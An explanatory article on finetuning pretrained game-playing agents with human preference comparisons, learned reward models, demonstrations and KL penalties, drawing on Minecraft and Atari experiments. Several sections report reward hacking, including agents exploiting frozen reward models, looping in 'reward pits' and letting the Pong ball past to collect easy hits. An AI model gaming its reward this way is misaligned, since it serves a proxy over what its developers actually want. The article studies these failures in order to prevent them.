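# Finetuning pretrained game-playing agents with human feedback and learned rewards

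## How a game-playing agent is given a new objective

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game at each moment and chooses the next move, such as a key press, mouse movement or joystick push. Researchers often build one in two stages. They first pretrain it on broad data, such as recordings of many people playing, and then finetune it, which means training it further towards a narrower objective. Language models go through much the same process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that finetuning on human judgements started largely in control problems and became widely known only with ChatGPT.

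Minecraft is a 3D game in which players collect blocks of material and craft them into tools and buildings. An agent trained on recordings of human players might be able to walk around and chop trees, and its developers might now want it to build a small wooden house. It can already make some of the necessary movements, but it has only been trained to imitate the recorded players, most of whom were doing something else.

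### Policies, rewards and imitation

Finetuning changes the agent's policy, which here is a neural network that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each possible next action. Facing a tree, the Minecraft agent might attack it with probability 0.7 and walk on with probability 0.3. The notation π_θ(a | o) means the probability of action a given observation o, where θ is the network's adjustable weights.

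Reinforcement learning adjusts those weights by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formalism. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward that comes h steps later multiplied by γ^h, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode can go. For the house-builder, a programmer might award one point for a finished house and nothing for anything else.

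Behavioural cloning needs no reward. It is supervised training of a policy to predict the actions recorded in demonstrations, and over a recording of T steps it minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t).$$

If the recorded player attacked the tree and the policy gave attacking a probability of 0.7, that step adds 0.36 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, pretrained a Minecraft agent this way on about 70,000 hours of online video. It could chop trees and occasionally make a crafting table zero-shot, meaning without training on those tasks in particular. Cloning trains an agent to copy the recorded play closely, good or bad, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that imitation alone cannot take an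 agent much beyond the person it copies. Finetuning can use more cloning, on a narrower set of recordings, or reinforcement learning on a reward.

### Where the goal comes from, and what training does with it

The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" combines two questions. The first is where the information about the goal comes from. It can come from demonstrations or from preference comparisons, in which a person watches two short clips of the agent's play and picks the one closer to the goal. It can also come from the game's own score, a hand-written reward such as points for each item on the way to a diamond, or another trained model's evaluations.

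Methods also differ in how they use that information during training. They may fit a reward model, a network that predicts how much reward a piece of behaviour deserves, and use its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning, or they may adjust the policy directly without a reward model.

Preference comparisons and learned rewards can be used together or separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare clips one to two seconds long and fitted a reward model to their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning also produces a learned reward, but from demonstrations rather than judgments of the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues used both demonstrations and comparisons, though in most of their runs a program generated the comparisons, known as synthetic preferences, from the true Atari score. In *Contrastive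 Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues trained the policy on preferences without a reward model.

| | A network learns the reward | No network learns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| People demonstrate or judge | Inverse reinforcement learning; human comparisons in Christiano and colleagues | Behavioural cloning; contrastive preference learning on human choices |
| A program, a fixed rule or another model supplies the goal | Synthetic preferences, as in most runs by Ibarz and colleagues | Game score; hand-written reward, as in VPT's reinforcement learning |

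Human feedback fills the upper row of the table and reward learning fills the left-hand column, so only one cell involves both. This distinction matters when interpreting results such as VPT's best-known achievement, crafting a diamond pickaxe, which came from reinforcement learning on rewards that the researchers wrote by hand. That result is evidence about imitation as a starting point, but not about whether reward models work.

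A reward model is optional, and the main reason to use one is that it saves human time. Once fitted, it can score every step the agent takes. Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues add that researchers can test the reward model by itself, as they would any supervised predictor.

Comparisons take a lot of human effort to collect, and a reward model fitted to only a few of them tends to overfit. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows this on two tasks with a simulated walking robot. The learned rewards bunched in the middle of the range while the true ones spread out, and agents trained on the learned rewards did substantially worse than agents trained on the true ones. The paper's method, which pretrains without rewards and then applies the comparisons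 directly, beat the usual two-stage methods on its benchmarks. However, all of those benchmarks used a fixed set of recordings with no further play. The case for a reward model is stronger when an agent has to discover the rewarded behaviour by playing, because it needs something to score its new attempts.

### From comparisons to numbers

A comparison contains no numbers, so a reward model needs a rule that links its predictions to people's choices. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R̂(σ) for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of a clip σ. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

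$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}.$$

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their total, 10.11, gives 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to the first clip. Equal reward sums give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

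Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. It minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum \big(\mu_1 \log q + \mu_2 \log (1-q)\big),$$

where q is the probability that the formula above gives to a choice of the first clip, and the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the annotator chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. If the annotator cannot compare the clips, the pair drops out. In the worked case a choice of the first clip costs 0.31 and a choice of the second costs 1.31, so a surprising answer moves the network further. Nobody tells the network which moment in the clip earned the choice. It has to pick that up from many pairs in which the same kind of moment recurs.

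The formula depends only on the difference between the sums, so totals of 12 and 11 give the same 73% prediction as totals of 2 and 1. The zero point of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and both Atari teams rescale the reward before the agent trains on it. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assume that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, so a single careless answer cannot produce an enormous loss.

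Methods without a reward model often keep the same formula but change its inputs. In contrastive preference learning, a clip's total is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the clip. Minimising the loss by ordinary supervised learning then makes the preferred clip's actions more probable relative to those of the other clip. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) instead uses the formula in reverse. Evaluators compare the same pair repeatedly, and if 73% of the answers favour the first clip, the method estimates that its value exceeds the other's by about 1. The policy update uses this estimated difference directly. This requires several answers for each pair, whereas a reward model can make do with one.

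### Holding the agent near its starting point

Once a reward exists, whatever its source, the agent could simply maximise it. Most finetuning of pretrained models adds a second term. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the usual objective for language models, and for a game-playing agent it reads

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

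Here τ is an episode that the current policy plays and R(τ) is its return, so the first term is the expected reward. The reference policy π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the pretrained policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. At a given observation it is the sum over actions of π_θ(a | o) log [π_θ(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)], and training averages this over the observations that the agent encounters. The weight β sets how much a given divergence subtracts from the reward.

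Suppose a pretrained agent attacks a tree with probability 0.7 and walks on with probability 0.3. If finetuning raises the probability of attacking to 0.95, the divergence at that observation is 0.20. If finetuning lowers it to 0.05, the divergence is 0.96, so a penalty on divergence discourages reversing a habit more than strengthening it.

Baker and colleagues reverse the order of the divergence, putting the pretrained policy first. In the formula above, the penalty at that observation would be at most 0.36 even if the agent stopped walking on altogether. With the pretrained policy first, the penalty grows without limit as the probability of a formerly common action approaches zero. They also found the weight hard to set, since it kept the agent from pursuing the reward when too high and failed to protect its skills when too low. They therefore started with a high weight and reduced it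 slightly after every round of training.

The penalty is meant to keep the agent from forgetting pretrained skills during finetuning that it will need later. For example, an agent learning to build houses that has so far earned reward only for collecting logs could lose the ability to place blocks before it has any wood to place. The penalty also helps with exploration. When no action has yet brought any reward, it pulls the agent back towards human-like behaviour, which leads to interesting places more often than random key presses do. For this reason, Baker and colleagues used the penalty instead of the usual bonus for randomness in the agent's actions.

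It also serves as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns high measured reward but fails at what the reward was meant to capture. Suppose the developers give the Minecraft agent a point for every plank it places. It could earn points all day by placing a plank, knocking it out and placing it again, without ever building a house. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. This condition is so strict that, over the set of all policies that choose actions by probability, two reward functions satisfy it only if one of them is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward.

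A useful proxy can nearly always go wrong somewhere. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an explanation that fits finetuning well: designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and heavy optimisation breaks this correlation. For example, the number of planks placed is a fair sign of house-building among human players, but not once an agent starts to maximise it. Staying close to the base policy keeps the agent where the proxy still tracks the true reward. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) says that language models are trained with the KL penalty to prevent reward hacking and preserve existing competence.

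*Correlated Proxies* recommends a different measure of closeness, which compares the states and actions that the finetuned and pretrained policies reach. This matters in long games, where a slight change in action probabilities at each step can, after thousands of steps, lead an agent to states the pretrained agent never reached.

### Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

A sparse reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions, so random play almost never earns it. In a simple example from Baker and colleagues, an agent plays Minecraft with the ordinary mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second. Even when it already faces a tree, it needs 60 consecutive attack actions to get one log. A random policy that attacks half of the time succeeds with probability (1/2)^60, or about 9 in 10 billion billion. It would play for more than three billion years, on average, before its first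 run of 60 attacks. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that have led to reward, so it can't improve a policy that never earns one.

The same arithmetic shows how pretraining helps. A policy that keeps attacking with probability 0.99 at each step gets the log 55% of the time. With probability 0.9, it gets the log only about 0.2% of the time, but that is still often enough for learning to begin, because a computer can run many attempts.

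Developers can also reward intermediate steps, such as getting the first log, planks or a door, but this helps less when the rewards are still far apart. VPT's reward covered every item on the route to a diamond pickaxe, yet Baker and colleagues still call it sparse because the next reward could be thousands of actions away. Human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. With VPT's discount factor of 0.999, a reward 10,000 actions away counts for about 0.005% of its value when the agent chooses its next move. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that intermediate rewards tend to reinforce behaviour that merely accompanies success, which is how reward hacking often starts.

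Comparisons might look like a way out, since a person can judge a clip in which the agent has scored nothing. They run into a similar problem. Suppose the event that the developers want appears in a share p of the clips, and that a program draws two clips at random. The chance that exactly one of them shows the event is

$$2p(1-p).$$

At p = 0.001, about 2 pairs in 1,000 are informative, compared with 320 in 1,000 at p = 0.2. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons per game for their main Atari runs with human annotators. That many comparisons would include about 11 informative pairs at p = 0.001 and 1,760 at p = 0.2. A pretrained policy helps largely by raising p before labelling starts.

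How strictly this limit holds depends on who judges the clips. A program that compares clips by the reward in each must call a tie when both score zero. Christiano and colleagues saw many such ties in Atari games with sparse rewards, though never a large majority, and considered ties informative as long as they are reasonably uncommon. People can often still choose between such clips. Hejna and colleagues describe two clips in which the agent fails to reach a goal, moving towards it in one and away from it in the other. The summed rewards are equal, but a human observer would hardly be indifferent. Similarly, somebody who wants a house will favour the clip in which the agent carries wood to the building site, even if neither clip shows any building.

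That helps with rare events but undermines the usual Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people add up the rewards they see. Hejna and colleagues assume instead that people judge regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Assmus and colleagues object that an annotator may not know what the best play is. Their version adds to the clip's reward a rough guess at how well the agent will do afterwards if it keeps playing the same way. This assumption requires less knowledge from the annotator and seems more plausible for a game the annotator has never mastered.

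Human comparisons can't reveal a goal if every clip shows the agent stuck against a wall. Ibarz and colleagues list poor coverage of the game as a main weakness of learning from comparisons alone. They estimate that a person conveys only a few hundred bits an hour this way. Annotators also skip pairs they can't tell apart. On simulated robot tasks, *CLARIFY* (2025) found that skipping hurts reward learning and that choosing clearer pairs recovers much of the loss. However, a selection method can only choose among clips the agent has already produced.

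### Four meanings of "new task"

Reports that a finetuned agent has "learned a new task" can mean quite different things, and rare rewards do not affect them all equally.

In the mildest sense of a new objective, the agent does more of what it already did. Baker and colleagues finetuned their pretrained agent by behavioral cloning on videos of the first minutes of Minecraft games. It then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before, which they describe as "only a refinement of existing skills". Rare rewards cause the least trouble in this case, because the agent already reaches the rewarded event occasionally.

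A new task may also be a new combination of known skills. The house-building agent has to chop wood, turn it into planks and place the planks in rows. If each skill comes up at the right moment one time in ten, independently of the others, all three come up in order one time in a thousand. The agent has every skill it needs, but if it is rewarded only for the finished house, it will seldom receive the reward. Rewarding each stage separately makes a large difference here.

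The claim that an agent has acquired a behaviour absent from its data is stronger, and difficult to establish. When Baker and colleagues finetuned an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of contractors building houses, it began to craft wooden and stone tools. It had not done this before, but the behaviour was hardly new to its data, since the finetuning recordings supplied examples of what to do. They similarly note that the pretrained agent never went through the whole sequence for smelting iron by itself, but that it had trained on videos of players using furnaces and might have some latent ability.

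In a cleaner example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The robot started from a random policy rather than a pretrained one, and it had no demonstration or programmed reward. The experiment shows that comparisons can specify a behaviour nobody has recorded, but it does not test how readily a pretrained agent would learn one.

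Finally, the new task may be a held-out game, one absent from the agent's pretraining data. The graphics, controls and rules can all differ, so even the ability to walk may not transfer. The difficulty depends on what the pretraining data contained. An agent trained on a dozen first-person shooters may learn another one more easily than the Minecraft agent learns to build a house.

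## Atari: comparisons alone, and comparisons added to demonstrations

Atari games suited early research on learned rewards because every game keeps a score. Researchers can hide the score while the agent trains on human judgements, then use it to check how well the agent plays. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with agents that started from random policies. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues ran similar experiments with agents that had first learned to imitate a person playing the same game. Together, the two papers show what an agent can learn from comparisons alone and what comparisons add after it has gained some skill from demonstrations.

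### Training from scratch on comparisons

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. The first had the agent play the game while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updated its policy to increase the reward predicted by the reward model. The second showed a person pairs of clips from the agent's play to compare. The third refitted the reward model to the most recent 3,000 comparisons. As the agent improved, people therefore saw better play, and the reward model could learn finer distinctions.

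To start the loop, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent and fitted the reward model to them before any reinforcement learning. They then requested comparisons at a falling rate, which was roughly half the initial rate after five million frames. To choose the clips, they trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

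They also had to keep the agent from learning the goal in other ways. They blacked out the on-screen score and didn't tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, because the end of a game hints at what to avoid.

The contractors who compared the clips first played each game for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 5,500 comparisons for one game took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

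The experiments covered seven games. With synthetic preferences, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the real score in BeamRider and Pong, using only 3,300 comparisons. In Seaquest and Qbert they got near that level more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched it, but they improved a good deal. The Breakout agent reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

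Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. The researchers suggest that this was due to human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven labelling. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on the contractors' answers beat the one trained on the true score, though this was a single run. The agent almost never overtook a car by random exploration, so it learned little from the score or from synthetic preferences based on it. The contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. The learning algorithm also mattered. Ibarz and colleagues later scored about 1,600 from synthetic preferences alone with a different algorithm,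 where the 2017 agent had scored 0.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training, but this worked badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had been trained only on clips from early play, so it captured just part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

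Random play earns some reward in most of these games, since a paddle that moves at random will sometimes hit the ball. It rarely does in Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. The 500 opening comparisons cover only 25,000 steps, so the chance that any of those clips shows the agent taking the key is around 5%.

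### Pretraining on demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and added three that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They pretrained their agents with DQfD, a method that *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced for training on the real game score.

DQfD's network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, rather than outputting action probabilities. This value is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from an occasional random one. Training reduces the difference between the network's estimate for an action and the sum of the reward that followed and the discounted value of the best next action.

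This causes trouble when the only data are a few minutes of human play. The person took one action in each situation, so nothing in the data fixes the values of the others. If the network happens to overrate one of them, the rule about the best next action spreads the error to earlier states. DQfD therefore adds an imitation loss,

$$J_E=\max_{a}\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E),$$

where a_E is the demonstrator's action and the margin ℓ is zero for that action and a positive constant for every other. Ibarz and colleagues set the constant to 1. Suppose the demonstrator climbed a ladder, and the network values climbing at 2.0 and its best alternative, jumping, at 1.5. The loss is 1.5 + 1 − 2.0 = 0.5. It reaches zero once climbing leads every other action by at least 1.

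After pretraining, the agent plays for itself and learns from a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations. It never discards the demonstrations, and the imitation loss keeps applying to them. Hester and colleagues found that methods mixing demonstrations into the agent's experience without an imitation loss did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge. In the hardest games, training drew on the demonstrations increasingly often as the agent reached new screens.

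DQfD, trained with the true score as its reward, averaged 4,740 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 40,908 in Private Eye. The previous bests were 3,706 and 15,807. Imitation without reinforcement learning scored below the demonstrator in all 42 games tested.

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the true score with a reward model. Their procedure ran as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations.
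2. It plays the game, and the annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. The reward model trains on these answers.
4. The agent goes through the demonstrations again. DQfD's value estimates need a reward for every step, and the reward model can now supply one.
5. The agent plays and trains on the predicted reward for 100,000 steps, the annotator compares clips from the new play, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million agent steps.

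The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, and shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's play. A person would need about nine hours to answer them all, at the paper's estimate of 750 answers an hour.

The demonstrations took far less time. An expert game tester recorded five episodes of Montezuma's Revenge (about 20 minutes of play) and about 12 minutes of Private Eye. Training on these recordings is pretraining in a narrow sense, because the agent saw only the game it would later play. An agent pretrained on thousands of hours of varied video has more skills it can use for a new objective, but may have none that fit the objective so exactly.

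### What demonstrations and comparisons each contributed

The experiment compared four setups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and demonstrations with comparisons plus automatic labels. To make the automatic labels, a program paired each clip from the agent's initial play with a random demonstration clip and marked the demonstration clip as better. The 500 opening comparisons contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels.

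Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, extra comparisons didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule of comparisons did better than an agent with the full 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them did about as well as the full set.

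Adding comparisons to the demonstrations beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games it did so in every condition, including the shortest schedule. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but in Enduro, where the demonstrator played poorly, the agent did better without them.

The table shows how much learning took place. It compares the demonstrator's score with the final scores of DQfD trained on the true score and DQfD trained on a reward model using all 6,800 synthetic comparisons and the automatic labels.

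| Game | Demonstrator's average | DQfD on the true score | DQfD on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |

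Adding demonstrations took the agent from no progress to 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, but that is only 9% of the demonstrator's average. Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, though the human used for comparison lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

Agents trained on the learned reward scored within about a third of those trained on the true score in Montezuma's Revenge, and scored higher in Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because an agent trained on the true score receives it at every step, while the reward model learned from labels on less than 1% of the play.

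Seaquest shows another weakness of comparisons. The player commands a submarine that must surface for air and can rescue divers by bringing them up. The agent never learned to surface. Shooting fish earns frequent small rewards, while delivering a full load of divers earns a large one, and a comparison only records which clip is better. Comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference in size only if other pairs happen to link the two through rewards in between. Hiding the end of each game made this worse, because the penalty for running out of air was smaller than the reward the agent gained by continuing to shoot.

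### How comparisons did harm in Private Eye

In Private Eye, a detective game, an agent that only imitated the demonstrations did much better than one that imitated them and then trained on comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues call the effect of the comparisons "seriously damaging". They reversed it by adding the automatic labels, which brought the agent to 52,000 points.

The likely explanation is that the game rarely gives any reward. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, a high proportion of the synthetic comparisons were ties between two clips without any reward. A reward model fitted mostly to ties gives little information about which behaviour is good. Reinforcement learning still maximises the model's predictions, so it can move the agent away from play that already worked. Rewards in Private Eye also vary widely in size. Hester and colleagues mention actions worth 25,000 points and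 others worth 10.

An automatic label, by contrast, is never a tie. It trains the reward model to rate situations from the demonstrations above those the agent reaches by itself. Ibarz and colleagues note that this is close to inverse reinforcement learning, so part of the success in Private Eye should be credited to reusing the demonstrations rather than to comparisons. The labels also pass on the demonstrator's faults. In Breakout, they lowered the score because the demonstrator never used the best strategy, which is to knock a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them.

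The demonstrations stayed important after pretraining. Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually removing the imitation loss so that a weak demonstrator wouldn't hold the agent back. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Later experiments in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge showed in more detail that agents can lose imitated skills during further training.

The imitated skill was also brittle. The researchers once accidentally blacked out the score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own view of the game. This reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations, which shows that it had learned something much narrower than how to explore a chamber. Adding noise and regularisation to make the agent more robust significantly hurt its performance.

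### Why human answers sometimes did worse than synthetic ones

Besides using synthetic labels, Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors to label all nine games. The human labels gave better results than the synthetic ones only in Beamrider. Results were similar in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the reward model learned to reward hits. After a miss, the ball comes back into play, often in an easy position. The agent could therefore sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and collecting an easy hit on the restart.

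One problem in Montezuma's Revenge was that the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The agent became passive, which makes sense when the reward penalizes death and almost every useful move is risky.

The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues, who had expected it to help, call "reward pits", places where the agent repeats a fruitless behaviour because the reward model keeps rewarding it. For example, if an annotator rewards steps towards a ladder, the agent can collect the reward again and again by walking up to the ladder, backing away and returning. The reward model receives only the last four frames of the game as input, so it can't distinguish the first approach from the fiftieth.

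The same habit had helped in Enduro, where contractors gave credit for progress towards overtaking. The difference seems to be how reliably progress leads to success in each game. A car that keeps gaining on the car in front will soon pass it, but a character can repeatedly head towards a ladder without ever getting the key.

The contractors also made simple mistakes, mislabelling 5% to 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic preferences at similar rates, performance barely fell in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Rare rewards may explain the difference. If a reward appears in 1% of clips, only around 135 of 6,800 random pairs contain exactly one rewarded clip, while an error rate of 5% would produce 340 wrong answers. If the errors are spread evenly, mistakes about unrewarded clips would outnumber the informative pairs.

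These findings come from only one run for each human-labelled condition, but they suggest that instructions alone won't prevent the problem. The contractors tried to guide the agent even though they had been told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had already guided one agent to good play would train a new agent even faster. They froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward model was still being updated.

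In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the true score collapsed, because the agent had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. The researchers link this partly to timing. The predicted rewards generally matched the true ones well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. In some games, an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late. For example, if the model gives the reward when the character is about to pick up an item, the agent may get the most reward by staying just short of it.

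This also shows the limits of checking a reward model on recorded play. The frozen models had worked well during the runs that produced them, but they failed when a new agent reached situations the labelled clips had not covered.

Ibarz and colleagues reply that people can repair such loopholes by continuing to label. Once an agent uses an exploit often, clips of it appear in the comparisons, the annotator ranks them lower and the reward model changes. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models and concluded that continued feedback effectively prevents it in Atari. The Pong agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on early labels alone are consistent with this.

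The repair has limits, however. The true score sometimes dropped for a while even with continued labelling, especially when the labels contained errors. The clips were a random sample, so an exploit had to become fairly common before the annotator was likely to see it. Labelling also slowed as training went on. The published schedule had about 2,900 comparisons in the first 10 million steps after the opening batch and only about 530 in the last 10 million, when the agent had been trained longest to maximise the reward.

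More labels also help only if the annotator recognises the mistake. In the human-labelled runs of Montezuma's Revenge, people kept labelling throughout training, but the reward pits remained because the annotators' preferences had created them. Finally, developers cannot build a reward model once and reuse it if it needs constant correction, because people would have to watch each new agent or round of finetuning.

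### Solving Montezuma's Revenge with the game's own score

Other researchers kept the true score and concentrated on exploration. Salimans and Chen used one demonstration, but their agent never imitated it. They placed the agent near the end of the recording, where a short sequence of actions was enough to match the demonstrator's remaining score. Once at least 20% of attempts succeeded, they moved the starting point slightly earlier. The agent then had to learn only a short new stretch before it reached a part of the game it could already play. Training continued until the agent started from the beginning.

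A toy problem shows the advantage of starting an agent near the goal and gradually moving the starting point backwards. The agent walks along a cliff for N steps, and at each step one of its two actions makes it fall. It gets a reward only at the end. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward, which is about a million when N is 20. With the moving starting point, the agent needs on the order of N steps to learn each of the N positions, or about 400 steps in total for the same N.

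In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the demonstration's 71,500. It picked up extra diamonds and exploited a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. A later version of DQfD had reached 29,384.

The method needs a simulator that can restore any moment of the recorded game. Training used 128 GPUs for two weeks and about 50 billion frames, compared with about 200 million for each agent in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. This was too much computation to repeat, so the researchers couldn't check how consistent the method was. The agent also depended on the game being predictable. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to about 10,000. The method worked much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall, where they couldn't find settings that let the agent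 learn the whole demonstration.

*Go-Explore* (2019) used no demonstration. The method keeps an archive of situations the agent has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, so it doesn't have to rediscover the way each time. A second phase then trains a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably when the game includes some randomness. In Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged 43,763 points with no special knowledge of the game and 666,474 with simple extra information. The later paper *First return, then explore* (2020) used the agent's room, coordinates, level and keys as the extra information and reported an average of 1,731,645. The exploration phase also found routes with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games tested.

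These results help explain the low scores in the preference experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD scored 4,640 points when trained on the true score and 3,000 when trained on a reward model. Agents trained on the true score improved from a few thousand points to tens of thousands or more with a different exploration method and far more computing. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the difficulty of finding rewards rather than from errors in the reward model.

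However, both methods rely on a reward that is correct wherever the agent goes. Salimans and Chen used the score to decide when an attempt had matched the demonstration, and *Go-Explore* used it to identify the best routes. A learned reward is least reliable in places that nobody has labelled, and an agent that explores aggressively will visit those places.

### How many comparisons newer methods need

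The Atari experiments are eight and nine years old, and their figures of 5,500 and 6,800 comparisons are not a fair guide to how many current methods need. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report good results with far fewer, mostly in simulated robotics and often under easier conditions.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the fewest comparisons. It trained simulated robot arms from a fixed set of recordings, with ten comparisons of 50-step clips per task. Its average score over ten tasks was 65, against 57 for the best rival method with the same ten comparisons.

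The saving came largely from the choice of questions. The method trains several reward models and uses each to estimate how well the agent will do in the long run. It then selects for comparison the two clips on which these estimates differ most. In a test on seven tasks, this selection gave an average score of about 83, compared with 58 for random pairs and 57 for pairs on which the reward models disagreed. The weak result for selecting by disagreement is consistent with the Atari work, where Christiano and colleagues found that it sometimes hurt performance and Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it did no better than random choice. Knowing where the reward model is uncertain helps little if the uncertainty is about behaviour that a good agent would never show.

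In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang and colleagues, a different team, also tested their reward-free pretraining with fewer labels. On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. A program, rather than people, made the comparisons.

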